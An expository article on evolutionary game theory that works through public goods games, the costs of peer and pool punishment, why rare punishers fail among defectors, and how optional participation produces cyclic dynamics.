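# How rare punishers and rewarders can spread among defectors in public goods games

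## The game, the strategies and how strategies spread

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to pay into a common pot. A multiplier enlarges the pot, and all the players share it equally, whether or not they paid. Economists run the game in laboratories and evolutionary theorists analyse it on paper, both as a model of joint efforts that people can profit from without helping, such as a collective hunt, an irrigation system or an inshore fishery. The group does best when everybody pays, but each player does better by not paying. Punishing those who don't pay, or rewarding those who do, can make paying worthwhile, but somebody has to bear the cost of the fines and rewards. A separate problem is how players willing to bear that cost could become common among players who contribute nothing. Stating this problem exactly requires a payoff rule, a list of strategies and an account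 of how strategies spread.

### The linear game

In the standard version, n players each choose whether to contribute a fixed amount c. A factor r multiplies the total, and each player receives one nth of the result. If k of the n players contribute, the payoffs are:

- for a contributor, rck/n − c
- for a defector, who takes part but contributes nothing, rck/n

The game is linear because each contribution adds the same amount, rc/n, to everybody's payoff, however many others contribute. The contributor also receives this amount, so *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2013) gives the net cost of contributing as c(1 − r/n), which is positive whenever r is smaller than n. In a group where everyone contributes, each player earns (r − 1)c, which is more than the zero earned in a group of defectors whenever r is larger than 1. When r is between 1 and n, each player therefore earns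 more by defecting, even though everyone would earn more if all contributed than if all defected. If r were larger than n, each player would earn more by contributing, and cooperation would need no further explanation.

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) used n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, and several later papers kept these values. If all five players contribute, the pot of 5 grows to 15 and pays out 3 to each, a profit of 2. If nobody contributes, everybody earns 0. If one of the five defects, the pot of 4 grows to 12 and pays out 2.4 to each, so the four contributors end with 1.4 and the defector with 2.4. The defector has gained 0.4, each of the others has lost 0.6, and the group's total has dropped from 10 to 8. Defecting gains a player the same 0.4 whatever the others do. A lone contributor among four defectors, for instance, loses 0.4 and gives each of them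 0.6. Players who work this out will defect, and so will players who merely copy whoever earns more.

### Who shares in a contribution

In *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009) call the rule above "self-returning" and compare it with an "others-only" rule, which divides each player's multiplied contribution equally among the other n − 1 players. Under the others-only rule, a contributor earns rc(k − 1)/(n − 1) − c and a defector earns rck/(n − 1). If everyone contributes, each player still earns (r − 1)c. But contributors now get back nothing from their own contributions, so a player always earns more by defecting, even when r is above n.

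With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1 the two rules give these payoffs:

| Group of five | Contributor, self-returning | Defector, self-returning | Contributor, others-only | Defector, others-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 contributors | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| 4 contributors, 1 defector | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 1 contributor, 4 defectors | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 5 defectors | – | 0 | – | 0 |

In large groups the difference hardly matters, because a contributor's share of her own contribution approaches zero as the group grows. Toshio Yamagishi chose the others-only rule for his 1986 experiments because he could only fit small groups in a laboratory but wanted them to behave like large ones.

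The choice between the two rules matters a good deal in small groups. Suppose players may decline to take part and only two of the five accept. Under the self-returning rule with r = 3, each unit a player contributes returns 1.5 units to her, so contributing is in her self-interest and the dilemma disappears, although a defecting partner would still earn more than she does. Under the others-only rule, the same two players face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. De Silva et al. report that a colleague called it a "sleight of hand" to derive cooperation from a model whose groups can shrink in this way, and they reworked the model under the others-only rule in response.

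Both rules are in current use, as García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) give players a share of the return on their own contributions, while *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (2012) divides each contribution among the other players. A result about how large r must be for cooperation to spread is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the model uses.

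### The strategies

A cooperator contributes and does nothing further. A defector takes part but contributes nothing. A non-participant stays out and receives a fixed payoff σ. Modellers usually set σ between 0 and (r − 1)c, so that staying out is better than playing in a group of defectors but worse than playing in a group of contributors. In a compulsory game, everyone selected must play. In an optional game, players may stay out, and a player who finds no partner also receives σ.

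Players using the remaining strategies all contribute c and spend something more to influence others. After the game, a peer punisher fines each defector in her group β, paying γ herself for each fine. With p peer punishers and d defectors in the group, each defector loses βp and each punisher pays γd. A pool punisher pays a fee G into a fund before the game, and the fund fines each defector B for every pool punisher in the group. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) focused on comparing these two forms of punishment in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. A rewarder spends her extra money on contributors instead, directly or through a fund.

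A peer punisher's costs depend on how many defectors she meets, so when there are none she pays nothing and earns as much as a cooperator. A pool punisher pays the fee G beforehand, even if there are no defectors. With the fee of 0.7 that Sigmund and colleagues used in their simulations, a pool punisher in a group of five contributors earns 1.3, while a cooperator earns 2. However, paying beforehand shows who supports the fund even when everyone contributes to the public good, whereas peer punishers look the same as cooperators until a defector turns up.

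That matters because of the second-order free-rider, a player who contributes to the public good but not to the punishment or reward that protects it. Consider a self-returning group of two peer punishers, one cooperator and two defectors, with β = 1 and γ = 0.3. The pot of 3 grows to 9, and each player receives 1.8. The defectors are each fined twice and end at −0.2. The punishers each pay for two fines and end at 0.2. The cooperator ends at 0.8. Punishment leaves the defectors with the lowest payoff in the group, but the cooperator earns the most because it contributes without paying to punish.

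The payoff rules also differ between papers that include both peer and pool punishers. Sigmund and colleagues use an others-only game, whereas *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (2022) uses a self-returning one.

### How strategies spread

In evolutionary game theory, each player has a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common, either because their users leave more offspring or, in most of the work on punishment, because other people imitate those users. The theory does not assume that players reason their way to the best choice.

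For very large populations the usual tool is the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of players using a strategy, π its average payoff and π̄ the average payoff in the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(π − π̄).

A strategy grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In a compulsory self-returning game with only cooperators and defectors, the cooperators' share x changes at the rate dx/dt = −x(1 − x)c(1 − r/n). In the five-player example, this rate is −0.4x(1 − x), which is negative whenever both strategies are present. Cooperators who start at 99 per cent of the population fall to 1 per cent after about 23 units of time.

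A strategy can invade if its users, while still a vanishingly small share of the population, earn more than the residents do. A population is stable if no rare alternative can invade it. Here defectors can invade cooperators but cooperators cannot invade defectors, so defection dominates. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes another pattern, bistability, in which each of two strategies does better when it is already common. Both populations are then stable, and the starting point determines which one the dynamics reach, because nothing in the equation can move a population from one side to the other.

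Real populations are finite, and in a finite population chance can do what selection does not. The models of this kind follow M players, from whom the game repeatedly draws random groups of n. From time to time a player compares her average payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−s(other's payoff − own payoff)]).

The number s measures how strongly payoffs affect whom players copy. At s = 0 a player copies the other with probability 1/2, whatever either earns, and as s grows very large players always copy a better earner and never a worse one. At s = 1 a player who sees someone earning 0.4 more switches with a probability of about 0.6, so mistakes are frequent. Some papers, including work by Hauert and colleagues, use a slightly different procedure in which the probability of copying a player rises with that player's payoff.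 Modellers also add a small exploration rate μ, the probability that a player tries a strategy at random. The literature still uses the biologists' term "mutation" for this, though it implies nothing genetic here.

Imitation alone can never bring back a strategy that has died out, so every new strategy enters through exploration, as a single player. If exploration is rare enough, that newcomer's strategy has either taken over or vanished before the next one appears. The chance that it takes over is its fixation probability, ρ. Write D(j) for the residents' payoff advantage when j players use the new strategy, and E(k) for exp[s × (D(1) + … + D(k))]. Then

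ρ = 1 / (1 + E(1) + E(2) + … + E(M − 1)).

If the two strategies always earn the same, every D is 0 and every E is 1. Each of the M players is then equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody ends up with, so ρ = 1/M. Selection favours a newcomer whose fixation probability is above this neutral benchmark and opposes one whose probability is below it.

In the five-player example, suppose a population of M = 100 plays the compulsory self-returning game. Under the average payoffs that Song and colleagues derive, cooperators earn 0.424 less than defectors, whatever the mix of the two. The gap is slightly wider than 0.4 because a cooperator cannot be her own co-player and so meets slightly fewer cooperators. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues find that selection favours cooperation only if r exceeds n(M − 1)/(M − n), which is 5.21 here rather than 5. With s = 0.1, a single cooperator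 among defectors takes over with a probability of about 0.0006, a sixteenth of the neutral 0.01, while a single defector among cooperators takes over with a probability of about 0.042. With s = 1, the cooperator's probability drops to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Fixation probabilities also give the long-run distribution, the share of time the population spends in each state. When exploration is rare, the population nearly always consists of a single type and occasionally jumps to another, at rates proportional to the fixation probabilities. In the example with s = 0.1, everybody defects about 98.5 per cent of the time. Traulsen and Hauert show that the finite model yields the infinite model's replicator equation as the population grows without bound. They also show that a rare strategy at a disadvantage has no realistic chance of fixation once M times the selection strength is large.

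### Starting punishment and keeping it

Whether punishers can spread when rare and whether they can persist once common are separate questions that need different calculations. Once punishers are common, defectors do badly, and the main threat is second-order free-riders, cooperators who contribute but do not punish. With peer punishment, cooperators and punishers earn the same when nobody defects, so a single cooperator can take over a population of M punishers by chance, with the neutral probability 1/M. Defectors can then invade. Fining the cooperators too, known as second-order punishment, does not obviously help. Sigmund and colleagues point out that somebody must then fine those who fail to fine the cooperators, and that when everyone contributes, there is no way to see which contributors would decline to punish.

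Hauert and colleagues list several explanations theorists have given for how punishment could remain stable, including a tendency to copy whatever is common, selection between groups, and further rounds in which players help those with a good reputation. These explain why a punishing population might last, but explain much less about how it arose. Copying the majority, for example, preserves whichever behavior is already common, so it also protects defection while most people defect.

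Emergence concerns the opposite case, in which nearly everyone defects and a rare punisher must fine almost every player she meets. García and Traulsen judge that cooperation is usually harder to evolve from nothing than to stabilise, and they observe that the classical test of an evolutionarily stable strategy does not show how a population reaches one. Punishment has nevertheless emerged, since it is widespread in human societies and occurs in other species. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) mentions superb fairy wrens that punish subordinates for failing to help. The subject here is how a strategy that pays to punish or reward can spread when it is rare in a population of defectors.

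## Why a rare punisher fails among defectors

Put one peer punisher into a group with n − 1 defectors. She is the only contributor, so the pot pays each player rc/n. She has given up c, and after the game she pays γ for each of her n − 1 fines. Her payoff is

rc/n − c − γ(n − 1).

With n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.3, a lone punisher's payoff among defectors is 0.6 − 1 − 1.2 = −1.6. A cooperator in her place would lose only 0.4, so three quarters of the punisher's loss comes from fining the defectors.

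With β = 1, each of her four co-players receives 0.6 from the pot, pays a fine of 1 and ends at −0.4. That is still more than she earns, and her strategy also has to compete with the defectors she doesn't meet. In a large population with hardly any punishers, nearly all defectors play in groups where nobody contributes or punishes, and they earn 0. Even in a population of 100, a given defector shares a group with the only punisher about 4 per cent of the time, so her fines lower the average defector's payoff to just −0.016.

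In these models, fines don't teach defectors to contribute, because a player changes strategy only by copying someone or by rare experiment, and the punisher has the lowest payoff of anyone they could copy. Ruling out learning from fines is a strong assumption, since people in laboratory experiments often contribute more once others can fine them.

### The 31 per cent threshold

How common would punishers have to be before punishing paid? Suppose that the population is very large and contains only punishers, with share w, and defectors. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, worked out the average payoffs for games of this kind. A player has n − 1 co-players, of whom on average (n − 1)w punish and (n − 1)(1 − w) defect. Punishers and defectors gain equally from their co-players' contributions, so that part cancels out of the comparison. What remains is:

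- for a punisher, −c(1 − r/n) − γ(n − 1)(1 − w)
- for a defector, −β(n − 1)w

Subtracting the defector's payoff from the punisher's gives the punisher's advantage:

−c(1 − r/n) − γ(n − 1) + (n − 1)(β + γ)w.

In the five-player example this is −1.6 + 5.2w. The −1.6 is the lone punisher's payoff again. The 5.2 arises because replacing a defecting co-player with a punishing one costs a defector another fine of 1 and saves a punisher 0.3, and each player has four co-players. Punishers earn more than defectors once w exceeds

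[c(1 − r/n) + γ(n − 1)] / [(n − 1)(β + γ)],

which here is 1.6/5.2, or about 31 per cent.

Changing one parameter at a time gives the following values:

| Change to the example | Lone punisher's payoff | Share of punishers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6 | 31% |
| Groups of 10 | −3.4 | 29% |
| Groups of 50 | −15.6 | 25% |
| Fine of 0.5 | −1.6 | 50% |
| Fine of 5 | −1.6 | 8% |
| Fining costs nothing | −0.4 | 10% |
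| Fining costs 1 | −4.4 | 55% |

A heavier fine β lowers the threshold but doesn't help a lone punisher, because her payoff doesn't depend on β. She would still fail if imposing fines cost her nothing, because she contributes to a pot that mostly benefits defectors. Even then, punishers would have to make up a tenth of the population before their fines outweighed that loss.

As groups get larger, the share of punishers needed for punishment to succeed falls somewhat, towards γ/(β + γ), here 23 per cent. But a lone punisher's loss grows by about 0.3 with each extra defector in the group, so punishers in large groups do far worse until they reach that threshold. The lower threshold depends on fines adding up without limit. For example, in a group of 50 where a quarter of the players punish, each defector pays about twelve separate fines.

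If fines are too small, punishers do worse than defectors however common they are. They can do better only if the fines from n − 1 punishers exceed the net cost of contributing, which in the example requires β > 0.1.

### Two stable states

With only these two types, the replicator equation is dw/dt = w(1 − w)(−1.6 + 5.2w). At a share of 30 per cent, punishers earn 0.04 less than defectors and decline. At 32 per cent, they earn 0.064 more and spread. The population is therefore bistable, ending up all defectors or all punishers depending on which side of the threshold between these shares it starts. Both outcomes are stable for much the same reason. A lone defector among four punishers receives 2.4 from the pot and pays four fines, ending at −1.6, the same payoff as a lone punisher among four defectors.

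Players earn 2 each in a population of punishers and nothing in a population of defectors, so everyone would gain if the whole population switched from defecting to punishing. Selection can't cause that switch when the share of punishers is below the threshold, because players copy whoever currently earns more, and defectors always do. While punishers are very rare, their share halves about every 0.43 units of time, four times as fast as the share of rare cooperators would halve.

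Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund added cooperators to the model, along with a "paradoxical" strategy of defecting while punishing other defectors. The population still ends either in universal defection or in a state where everybody contributes and enough contributors are punishers. In the running example, the threshold is 10 per cent, because a new defector saves the net contribution of 0.4 but expects to pay the same amount in fines if a tenth of her co-players punish.

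So punishers can protect a contributing population with a share of 10 per cent, but need 31 per cent to spread when everybody else defects. The thresholds differ because punishers among contributors have nobody to fine and so pay nothing. But cooperators then earn just as much as punishers, so nothing keeps the punishers' share above 10 per cent. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund conclude that random shocks will eventually bring such a population to universal defection. When they replaced the replicator dynamics with a rule under which players always copy a better earner, every population containing defectors, cooperators and punishers went to defection directly.

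### A lone payer into a punishment fund

In the self-returning game, a lone pool punisher with fee G among defectors earns rc/n − c − G, which is −1.1 with the fee of 0.7 that Sigmund and colleagues used. They used the others-only rule, under which she gets nothing back from her own contribution and earns −1.7.

At these values, paying one fee costs less than imposing four fines, so a lone pool punisher loses less than a lone peer punisher. In groups of 50 the gap is much wider, about −1.6 against −15.6, because the fee doesn't grow with the number of defectors. But the pool punisher still earns less than the defectors, and even this smaller disadvantage keeps her strategy from spreading.

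The threshold for pool punishers is calculated in the same way. If B is the fund's fine per pool punisher, a pool punisher's advantage in the self-returning game is −c(1 − r/n) − G + (n − 1)Bw. With B = 1 this is −1.1 + 4w, so pool punishers have an advantage only when they make up more than 27.5 per cent of the population. The slope is 4, compared with 5.2 for peer punishers, because additional punishers reduce a peer punisher's cost of punishing but not a pool punisher's fee.

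A fund with a very low fee can have an even higher threshold. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, set the fee at 0.1 and the fine at 0.16 per payer, with the same n, r and c as here. A lone payer then earns −0.5, much better than −1.1. But the fines are so small that pool punishers earn more than defectors only once they make up about 78 per cent of the population. In the compulsory game, Sasaki and colleagues found the same two stable states, all punishers or all defectors.

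One person's fee will hardly pay for an inspector or a court, a practical difficulty that the payoff formula leaves out. Sasaki and colleagues note that many modellers therefore assume the fund works only once a minimum number of players, more than one, have paid into it. If the minimum is two and payers get no refund, a lone payer still ends at −1.1, and the defectors around her now escape the fine. In the example with B = 1, this raises the threshold from 27.5 to about 37 per cent, because groups with a single payer no longer punish anyone.

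The outcome could be different if players committed their money only after learning that enough others would join them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modeled this kind of coordination in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. The pool punishers here commit their money without that assurance, as do those in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), where each punisher advances a fixed sum to the sanctioning institution.

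### Remedies that need punishers to be common already

Second-order punishment makes no difference to a lone punisher among four defectors, because there is no cooperator to fine, and she still earns −1.6. If a cooperator replaces one of the defectors, second-order punishment leaves her worse off. Without it, she receives 1.2 from the pot, contributes 1 and pays 0.9 to fine the three defectors, ending at −0.7. Fining the cooperator as well, at the full rate, lowers her payoff to −1.0. The fine also lowers the cooperator's payoff from 0.2 to −0.8, but cooperators in all the other groups are unaffected.

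Hauert and colleagues included this kind of fine on cooperators in their 2007 model, varying it from zero to the full fine on defectors. Punishers could impose it only when the group contained a defector. Its size had little effect on the results because, when new strategies appear rarely, punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom all present at once, so punishers have few chances to fine cooperators.

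Second-order punishment through a fund has its own threshold. At the values that Sasaki and colleagues used, a pool punisher in a population of cooperators gives up 0.1 that the others keep, and punishers must reach about 16 per cent of the population before the fines they impose make up for this loss. Adding another order of punishment, by fining those who fail to fine the non-punishers, doesn't help. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish*, observes that higher-order punishers can't establish themselves among defectors either.

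Reputation also does little to help a rare punisher among defectors. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund considered contributors who, with a small probability, defect when they know that none of their co-players punishes. A known punisher keeps these players contributing, which gives punishers an advantage over cooperators. The reputation model therefore stabilises punishment much better than the basic one. Among defectors, however, a lone punisher has no other contributors to influence. She gains only because she sometimes stops contributing herself. If she does so 20 per cent of the time, her average payoff rises from −1.6 to −1.52.

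### How long drift takes

In a finite population, punishers can pass the threshold by luck if players repeatedly copy them by mistake, even though they earn less than defectors. With M = 100 and the example's parameters, punishers earn more than defectors once there are 32 of them, so a single punisher's strategy has to spread to 31 more players against selection before selection favors it.

A lone punisher's chance of taking over a population of defectors depends on how closely players attend to payoffs. Under the copying rule with s = 0.1, the probability is about 0.0025. That is a quarter of the 0.01 expected without selection, but four times the probability for a lone cooperator, whom selection never comes to favour. With s = 1, the punisher's probability drops to about 2 × 10⁻¹².

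If punishers and defectors were the only types, punishers would eventually take over despite this tiny chance. They would then stay for an extremely long time, because a lone defector is even less likely to take over a population of punishers. But cooperators can replace punishers, and defectors can then replace cooperators. Hauert and colleagues calculated how a population moves between the three types in a compulsory game, with M = 100 and the same payoffs. A single cooperator takes over a population of punishers with the neutral probability of 0.01. A single defector then takes over the cooperators with a probability of 0.08, in about 50 periods on average when it succeeds.

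Under Hauert and colleagues' copying rule and parameters, a single punisher has about a one-in-a-million chance of taking over a population of defectors. A population of punishers typically lasts until roughly a hundred cooperators have appeared in it, one after another, while a population of defectors typically lasts until about a million punishers have appeared. In the long run, the population consists of defectors 100 per cent of the time, after rounding. Hauert and colleagues also simulated the game with an exploration rate of 0.001, and defectors won in the long run even when the population began with only punishers.

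This result assumes that payoffs have a fairly strong influence on whom people copy. With a weaker influence of s = 0.1, the fixation probabilities imply that the population in the compulsory game consists of defectors about 72 per cent of the time, punishers about 23 per cent and cooperators about 5 per cent. Punishers take over more easily in this case because players copy almost at random, even though a rare punisher still earns less than the defectors.

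Frequent experimenting also changes the outcome. Hauert and colleagues found that punishers did prevail in the compulsory game at large exploration rates. Experimenting steadily introduces new defectors for the punishers to fine. Cooperators who don't pay to fine defectors can then no longer easily spread through drift, because they would have to share the population with active punishers. A rare punisher therefore has the most difficulty when people mostly imitate success and seldom try anything else.

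### A problem that theorists left open

Theorists first explained how punishment remains stable once it is common, which was the easier half of the problem. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that a rule can persist once most people punish those who break it, even if the rule isn't useful. If the majority fines everyone who fails to perform some pointless ritual, people do better by performing it. Because the argument works for any common rule, it can't explain how a particular rule became common.

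Boyd and Richerson also considered punishers who gain privately from punishing. According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary, if this gain exceeds the cost, punishment can increase at first, but never beyond a modest share of the population. This gives rare punishers a way to start, but it assumes a private gain that a lone punisher lacks in the standard game, where she pays 1.2 for her fines and gets nothing back.

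Over the next fifteen years, theorists found more ways to keep punishment stable, and the question of its origin became more conspicuous. Hauert and colleagues quote the psychologist Andrew Colman, who complained in 2006 that the puzzle of altruistic punishment had merely replaced the puzzle of cooperation. In a 2007 review, Sigmund wrote that punishers cannot invade and can themselves be invaded. He described the emergence of punishers as an open issue in models that rely on conformity or reputation. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues likewise wrote in *Public Goods with Punishment and Abstaining in Finite and Infinite Populations* (2008) that punishment typically fails to gain a foothold.

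The debate has continued, as García and Traulsen noted in 2025, but it now has some candidate answers. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2022) combines two of them, competition between groups and the freedom to stay out of the game. In the 2007 model, with the same payoffs and the same population of 100, punishers almost never dominated when everyone had to play, but they dominated most of the time when players could opt out.

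## How the freedom to stay out breaks the hold of defectors

In 1755 Rousseau described hunters who need one another's help to catch a stag, although each could catch a hare alone. Compulsory public goods games have no such solo option. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, added one by giving a fixed payoff σ to anyone who stays out. They found that this option alone, without punishment or reward, keeps defectors from dominating a population permanently. The team published the result in two papers, *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (2002), which sets out the main argument, and *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games* (2002), which contains the mathematics.

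In the model, n players are repeatedly drawn at random from a large population and offered a game. The S players who accept play the self-returning game among themselves, so each receives 1/S of the pot instead of 1/n. A lone volunteer receives σ, like the non-participants. Players choose a strategy before the groups form, so nobody can join or leave in response to who else is taking part.

As before, σ must lie between 0 and (r − 1)c, which is 2 when r = 3 and c = 1. The numbers below use σ = 1 and n = 5.

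### Once around the cycle

In a population of defectors, everyone earns 0. A lone punisher or cooperator would earn less than 0, but a lone non-participant earns σ = 1 whatever anybody else does, so non-participation can spread however rare it is at first. While non-participants are rare, their share doubles about every 0.7 units of time. Defectors earn a little more once most players have left, because a defector without a partner also receives σ, but they never earn more than the non-participants.

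When nearly everyone stays out, cooperators can return. A single cooperator has nobody to play with and earns 1 like the rest. Two cooperators sometimes land in the same sample, and then each earns 2. If cooperators make up 1 per cent of the population and there are no defectors, a cooperator finds a partner about 4 per cent of the time and earns 1.04 on average. Growth is slow at first because rare cooperators seldom meet. Their share takes about 13 units of time to double from 1 per cent, and about 125 from 0.1 per cent. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) also notes that the population changes much more slowly near full non-participation than near full cooperation or full defection.

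As cooperators spread, the groups fill up again, and defectors take over as they do in the compulsory game. Earnings then fall towards 0, and staying out is again the better choice. The three strategies beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) also reported this pattern from an experiment with students, in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*.

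### Why cooperators gain in small groups

When cooperators return, a few defectors are usually still around to exploit them. Whether cooperators can outgrow these defectors depends on the size of the groups that actually play.

In a group of S players, a contributor gets back rc/S from her own contribution. With r = 3 and c = 1, she gains 0.5 by contributing in a pair, breaks even in a group of three, and loses 0.25 in a group of four and 0.4 in a group of five. When most of the five sampled players stay out, most games that take place are between two players.

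Suppose that cooperators and defectors are equally common and pair up at random. For every two mixed pairs there will be, on average, one pair of cooperators and one pair of defectors:

| Pairs | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of cooperators | 2 | – |
| Two mixed pairs | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One pair of defectors | – | 0 |
| Average over the four pairs | 1.25 | 0.75 |

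Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in every mixed pair, yet cooperators earn 0.5 more on average. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group can reverse when one pools the groups. It arises here because a cooperator always has at least one contributor in her group, herself. She makes up half of a pair but only a fifth of a group of five.

Hauert and colleagues illustrate the paradox with two groups of ten and r = 5. One group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn 0, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6. This result depends on an unusually uneven sorting of players into groups. If the groups formed at random, defectors would earn 0.5 more than cooperators on average. Pairs need no special sorting, which is why the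 optional game can rely on random group formation.

### How many players must stay out

Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and non-participants. The expected payoffs are:

- for a non-participant, σ
- for a defector, σzⁿ⁻¹ + rc × [x/(1 − z)] × [1 − (1 − zⁿ)/(n(1 − z))]
- for a cooperator, the defector's payoff minus cF(z), where F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)zⁿ⁻¹ − (r/n)(1 − zⁿ)/(1 − z)

The first term of the defector's payoff applies when all n − 1 others stay out, which happens with probability zⁿ⁻¹. The second term covers the games that go ahead. In a group of S players, a defector has S − 1 co-players, of whom a share x/(1 − z) contribute, so she expects rc × [x/(1 − z)] × (S − 1)/S. The last bracket is the average of (S − 1)/S over the possible group sizes.

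F(z) is the average net cost of contributing, per unit contributed. It combines the gain from contributing in small groups with the loss in large ones, weighted by how often each size occurs. Neither σ nor the ratio of cooperators to defectors enters it, so the share of players who stay out decides by itself whether cooperating or defecting pays better. When half the participants cooperate, the payoffs in the running example are:

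| Share staying out | Cooperator | Defector | Non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1 |

Cooperators do better than defectors once about 46 per cent of the population stays out. Their advantage shrinks again as that share nears 100 per cent, because hardly anyone finds a partner. Hauert's online tutorial, *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (2005), gives the rule of thumb that cooperators do better when the typical group is smaller than r. The rule is only approximately right, since at the point where cooperators and defectors do equally well, a participant's group has slightly more than three members on average, counting herself.

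Small groups would help cooperators even if nobody chose to leave. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, Ginsberg and Fu (2017) studied players who never choose to stay out but sometimes miss a game by chance, for instance because of a flooded road. Each player has the same fixed probability of absence, whatever her strategy. In a large population, selection again favours cooperators when F is negative, with the probability of absence in place of z. For groups of five, r must then exceed about 4 if players miss a fifth of their games, and 3 if they miss 46 per cent. Above that threshold, cooperators keep their advantage however common they become, because their success doesn't make anyone more likely to attend. When staying out is a strategy, the success of cooperators draws players back into the game, and the larger groups then favour defectors.

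### Why the multiplier must exceed 2

In a pair, the smallest group that can play, contributors get back rc/2 from their own contribution. If r is 2 or less, no player gains by contributing in a group of any size, so F(z) stays positive however many players stay out. If r is above 2 but below n, Hauert and colleagues prove that F(z) crosses zero exactly once between z = 0 and z = 1.

To see what follows, let f = x/(x + y) be the share of cooperators among those who take part. The replicator dynamics then become two equations:

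- df/dt = −f(1 − f)cF(z)
- dz/dt = [σ − (r − 1)cf] × z(1 − z)(1 − zⁿ⁻¹)

Cooperators gain on defectors when more than 46 per cent of players stay out. Participation grows when f is above σ/((r − 1)c), which is one half in the example. When most players take part and most participants cooperate, the groups are large, so f falls. Once it drops below one half, players start to leave. After 46 per cent have left, f rises again, but players keep leaving until it is back above one half. Participation then recovers, and the population returns to where it began.

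It returns exactly, without spiralling inwards or outwards, because a certain combination of f and z stays constant along each path. With c = 1, that quantity is

σ ln f + (r − 1 − σ) ln(1 − f) + (1 − r/n) ln z + (r/2 − 1) ln(1 − z) + R(z),

where R(z) stays within fixed bounds. If r is between 2 and n, all four logarithms have positive coefficients. The whole expression then falls towards minus infinity whenever any strategy's share of the population approaches zero. A population that starts with a finite value can therefore never lose a strategy, and it circles for ever around a rest point. If r is below 2, the coefficient of ln(1 − z) is negative and this barrier disappears.

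With r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, for example, participation grows as long as more than 62.5 per cent of participants cooperate. But that share only falls, so every burst of cooperation ends with the population back in non-participation, and another begins only after a random shock. Traulsen and Hauert group r = 2 with the values below it.

The condition also rules out a lasting cycle in two-player games, because a two-player game is a dilemma only if r < 2. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert confirm that when a randomly mixing population plays in pairs, everyone always ends up staying out.

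Once the multiplier r exceeds 2, raising it further can draw in more defectors without adding cooperators. At the rest point of the running example, 27 per cent of the population cooperate, 27 per cent defect and 46 per cent stay out. Raising r to 4 leaves cooperators at 27 per cent but increases defectors to 53 per cent, while the share staying out falls to 20 per cent. If r is kept at 3 and the exit payoff σ is raised to 1.5 instead, the share staying out remains at 46 per cent, while cooperators rise to 40 per cent and defectors fall to 13 per cent. Doubling the group size to ten leaves cooperators and defectors equally common but raises the share staying out to 76 per cent.

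### No better off than staying out

Over one full cycle, each strategy's share returns to its starting value, so its growth rate averages zero. Since that growth rate is the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff, all three strategies must earn the same average payoff over the cycle. Non-participants always earn σ, so cooperators and defectors also average σ. With σ = 1, raising r from 3 to 4 leaves the long-run average at 1 because additional defectors offset the gain. Hauert and colleagues named their mechanism after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in whose country people have to run to stay in the same place.

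How regular the cycle is depends on how players learn. When Hauert and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who each copied a randomly chosen player if that player earned more, the oscillations persisted. If players instead switch to whichever strategy is currently best, the oscillations die down and the population settles into a mixture of all three strategies. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund add that when such a population starts near full defection, it first moves to non-participation and stays there until a random shock moves it away.

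Under the replicator dynamics, a population cycles along a closed path, but nothing pulls it back to that path after a disturbance. Chance events in a finite population therefore move it from one path to another. In the simulations of *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates* (2008), the swings widened until two strategies died out, usually leaving only non-participants. The cycle then stops unless exploration brings the other strategies back.

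Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, found that the mixture can become steady under the replicator dynamics if the population is divided into two parts whose members play together but copy only players from their own part. From many starting points the shares then spiral in to fixed values, but not when nearly everybody in one part starts with the same strategy. This steadies cooperation without increasing it, and players still earn σ.

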